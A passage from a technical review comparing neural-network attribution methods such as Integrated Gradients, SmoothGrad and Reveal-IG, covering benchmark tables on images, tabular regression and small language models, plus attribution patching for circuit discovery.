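| Direct optimisation, no filter | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 |

Direct optimisation has by far the highest insertion score, but it keeps 79% of that score when the channels responsible for the original prediction are switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the low values of $\rho$ for the other methods are not simply due to losing channels.

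A second test used an all-black image. The optimiser could only mix black pixels with its uniform reference colour, but on VGG16 the pattern of the mask alone made the network predict the requested class in 94.7% of trials. A filter that blocks updates pushing the internal activations away from their values for the original image reduced this rate to 0.1% and returned $\rho$ to the usual range.

A high insertion score alone therefore does not show that a map explains the original prediction. Low values of $\rho$ suggest that ordinary gradient methods do not exploit this loophole. The reputations of Adversarial Gradient Integration and Negative Flux Aggregation rest largely on insertion scores, so it would be useful to measure $\rho$ for both.

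The measure is limited because switching a channel off can create an unnatural internal state. Zhang and McMillan use $\rho$ to rank methods rather than to certify them. On a vision transformer, where they masked image patches instead of channels, direct optimisation had a ratio of 0.453, slightly below the 0.467 and 0.462 of two established methods.

### Rankings with and without signs

Murphy and Shrestha compared Reveal-IG with seven other methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They replaced pixels with those from a blurred copy of the image and scored each map by its insertion score minus its deletion score. They scored each map twice, once ranking pixels by the size of their attributions and once counting only positive attributions.

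| Method | ResNet-50, by size | ResNet-50, positive only | ViT-B/16, by size | ViT-B/16, positive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.073 | 0.021 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | 0.326 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.164 | 0.209 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.149 | 0.198 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.225 | 0.243 |
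| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.177 | 0.100 | 0.280 | 0.260 |
| Blur-IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.366 | 0.269 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.495 |

Integrated Decision Gradients gives more weight to the parts of the path where the class score changes quickly, and Blur-IG follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one. Blur-IG and Reveal-IG have close scores, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap on both networks, when attributions are ranked without regard to sign. Reveal-IG has a clear lead when only positive attributions count.

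SmoothGrad scores about twice as high as Integrated Gradients when pixels are ranked by the size of their attributions, but only about a quarter as high when the ranking uses only positive attributions. A linear model shows why. Replacing a pixel's value $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. Suppose the weight is −2, the pixel's value is 0.1 and the replacement is 0.5. Replacing the pixel lowers the output by 0.8, so the pixel supports the class compared with its replacement, even though its gradient is negative. SmoothGrad correctly gives the slope of −2, but the test counts this as evidence against the class. The positive-only ranking therefore judges SmoothGrad by the effect of replacing pixels with a baseline, although SmoothGrad measures the effect of local changes. Multiplying the SmoothGrad values by $x_i - r_i$ would make the comparison fairer. The recourse test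 in the previous section had the opposite mismatch, since it judged path attributions by the effect of local changes.

The treatment of signs may also affect the flux study. Li and colleagues describe adding the pixels with the largest attribution values first. If the SmoothGrad maps kept their signs, this rule would add pixels with steep negative slopes last for SmoothGrad but near the start for the flux algorithm, which mostly returns positive values.

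Murphy and Shrestha also measured Sensitivity-n, the correlation between the summed attributions of randomly removed sets of pixels and the resulting change in the class score. Reveal-IG had the highest correlations, 0.080 on ResNet-50 and 0.081 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.020 and 0.023 for Integrated Gradients and slightly negative values for SmoothGrad. Even a correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation, so none of these maps is a good predictor of how removing an arbitrary set of pixels will change the score.

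Another measure was the share of positive attribution that falls on the object. On ResNet-50, Integrated Decision Gradients had the highest share at 61%, followed by Reveal-IG at 60%. Integrated Gradients had 52%. This measures agreement with a person's outline of the object, so a network that relies on the background should score low.

### Tabular data

The same comparison covers three regression datasets on bicycle rentals, Californian house prices and wine quality. For each one, Murphy and Shrestha trained a small network and explained 1,000 test examples. Their signed test reveals the features from the most positive attribution to the most negative, then in the reverse order, and subtracts the area under the second curve from the area under the first:

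| Method | Bicycle rentals | House prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.098 | 0.017 | −0.587 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.131 | −0.393 | −0.660 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.819 | 2.229 | 1.371 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.636 | 2.125 | 1.116 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.010 | 2.348 | 1.505 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.973 | 2.183 | 1.438 |

KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from the model's outputs, does best on all three datasets. The gradient and SmoothGrad again do badly because a slope can have the wrong sign for this test. A feature with a positive slope lowers the prediction if its value is below the reference.

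When the signs of the attributions are ignored, SmoothGrad's results are more mixed than on images. One test keeps the top 20% of features, replaces the rest with their training averages and measures how far the prediction moves, with a smaller change being better. On house prices, the prediction moved by 0.905 with SmoothGrad's ranking and 0.534 with Integrated Gradients' ranking. The opposite test replaces the top 20%, so a larger change is better, and SmoothGrad scored 1.399 to Integrated Gradients' 1.011. On the other two datasets, the methods were mostly close. Integrated Gradients also used the training average as its baseline here, which may give it an advantage in these tests.

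Murphy and Shrestha also measured how much the attributions can change when the input moves slightly. SmoothGrad cut this instability by more than half compared with the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients was more stable than SmoothGrad on all three datasets, and Reveal-IG was more stable still. On house prices, instability was 80.6 for the gradient, 38.8 for SmoothGrad, 13.9 for Integrated Gradients and 6.8 for Reveal-IG.

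### The perturbation decides the winner

In the life-expectancy test by Han and colleagues, Integrated Gradients did best when the test replaced features with zeros, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added noise. The pattern held whether the test changed the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked features. It also held for several networks and for a second dataset, of 9,871 applications for home-equity credit.

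For a linear model, we can derive this result. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by $|w_i x_i|$, while adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes it on average by

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\;|w_i|$$

In the example of the two investments, setting the first to zero lowers the total by 105,000 dollars, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 10,000. Adding noise of 100 dollars to the first changes the total by about 84 dollars, and adding it to the second changes the total by about 798. Each kind of attribution is exactly right for one test but ranks the investments in the wrong order for the other.

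When pixels are ranked by the size of their attributions, Integrated Gradients does not beat SmoothGrad on images in insertion and deletion tests, even though the argument above suggests it should, since these tests replace pixels outright. A pixel rarely matters on its own, and a few scattered pixels do not form an object that the network can recognise, so the smoothness of a map can matter more than whether its values measure the effect of replacing pixels.

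### The cost of a map

The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. The first five rows and the flux rows below use the settings of Li and colleagues, and the others follow from the settings used by each method's developers:

| Method | Work for one map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 gradient |
| SmoothGrad | 20 gradients |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 20 steps |
| Integrated Gradients | 100 gradients |
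| Expected Gradients | 250 gradients |
| Negative flux, 1 point | About 2 search steps |
| Negative flux, 20 points | 33 to 39 search steps |
| Reveal-IG | 500 gradients |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration, 20 classes | Up to 800 gradients |

The flux algorithm saves more computation relative to Adversarial Gradient Integration than Li and colleagues claim. They list 20 steps for that method, but this is the maximum for a single false class, and the scores in their table come from 20 classes.

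On tabular data, Reveal-IG is slow for a different reason, because it averages over values from the training set. It took about 1.5 seconds per explanation on the bicycle data, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME.

### Language models and the empty sentence

A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Attribution methods can then measure how much each token mattered to the model's prediction of the next word. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The tests used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where predicting the last word requires the whole passage, and 1,000 German–English translations from IWSLT2017.

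The test replaces the 5%, 10% and 20% highest-ranked tokens with zeros and combines the resulting drops in the log-probability of the correct word. A larger drop is better. Integrated Gradients used 20 points on the line from an all-zero input to the full text. The competitors here are the length of the plain gradient at each token, and the length of the gradient multiplied by the embedding:

| Model | LAMBADA: gradient | LAMBADA: input × gradient | LAMBADA: Integrated Gradients | Translation: gradient | Translation: input × gradient | Translation: Integrated Gradients |
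|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.68 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.64 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.78 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.34 |

Integrating along the path gave worse results than input × gradient in six of the twelve cases, almost the same results in five and better results in one. Liu and colleagues conclude that path integration worsens attributions for language models while requiring about 20 times the computation. The table supports this for LLaMA and for most of the Gemma results. For Qwen, path integration required more computation but did not make the attributions worse.

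The proposed explanation is that the model behaves abnormally near the start of the path, where the input is close to all zeros and little of the sentence remains. Language models tend to put a lot of attention on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are, a phenomenon known as an *attention sink*. Close to zero, the gradients are large and fall almost entirely on these early tokens, so they dominate the integral. In one example, the gradient attributed the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia", while Integrated Gradients attributed it mostly to the beginning of the text. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

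Integrated Gradients uses a path that shrinks every token at once, whereas the test replaces at most a fifth of the tokens with zeros and leaves the rest intact. Most of the path therefore passes through inputs unlike those in the test, even though the test uses the same zeros as the baseline, which should, if anything, have favored the method.

The replacement also affects this comparison. When Liu and colleagues used padding tokens instead of zeros, Integrated Gradients was still clearly worse than input × gradient on both LLaMA models, but the two methods performed almost equally on Qwen and Gemma. Integrated Gradients no longer had large deficits on Gemma, and its one clear win also disappeared.

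### Integrated gradients in circuit discovery

Integrated gradients have a better record in *circuit discovery*, the search for the internal components of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. The standard technique is activation patching. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted version, for example with a name changed. They replace one component's activation in one run with its activation from the other and measure how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every component.

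Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the estimate for component $c$ as

$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}(x)$$

where $a_c$ is the component's activation, $x$ the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one and $L$ the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The estimate fails where the gradient is close to zero, which is the saturation problem again. Let $L = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, with a clean activation of 2 and a corrupted one of 0. Patching lowers $L$ from 1 to 0, but the estimate is $(0 - 2) \times 0 = 0$.

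EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) replaces the single gradient with an average along the line between the two prompts. In the example, the average slope is ½, which gives the correct estimate of −1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the method as a remedy for this failure. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses it in all its circuit experiments as a more accurate approximation to patching than the single gradient, and *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) calls its performance state of the art, citing a 2025 benchmark. These papers show that researchers trust the method enough to build on it, but the papers rely on earlier tests for evidence of its accuracy.

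The path could help here and do harm in the token comparison for two reasons. Both ends of the path are real prompts, so it does not start from an empty sentence. Activation patching also concerns the difference between two specific inputs, which is what path methods measure.

The match is still imperfect. As *Beyond Patching* describes it, the line runs through the input embeddings, and the activations inside the network do not generally change at a constant rate along it. Multiplying their total change by an average gradient therefore only approximates a path integral, and completeness is no longer guaranteed. Moving along the line also changes all the components together, while patching changes only one.

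Methods other than integration can also improve on the single gradient. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and needs two forward passes and one backward pass. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, its estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with true patching effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. In a separate test on circuits made of sparse features, it was about as faithful as integrated gradients without the extra computation.
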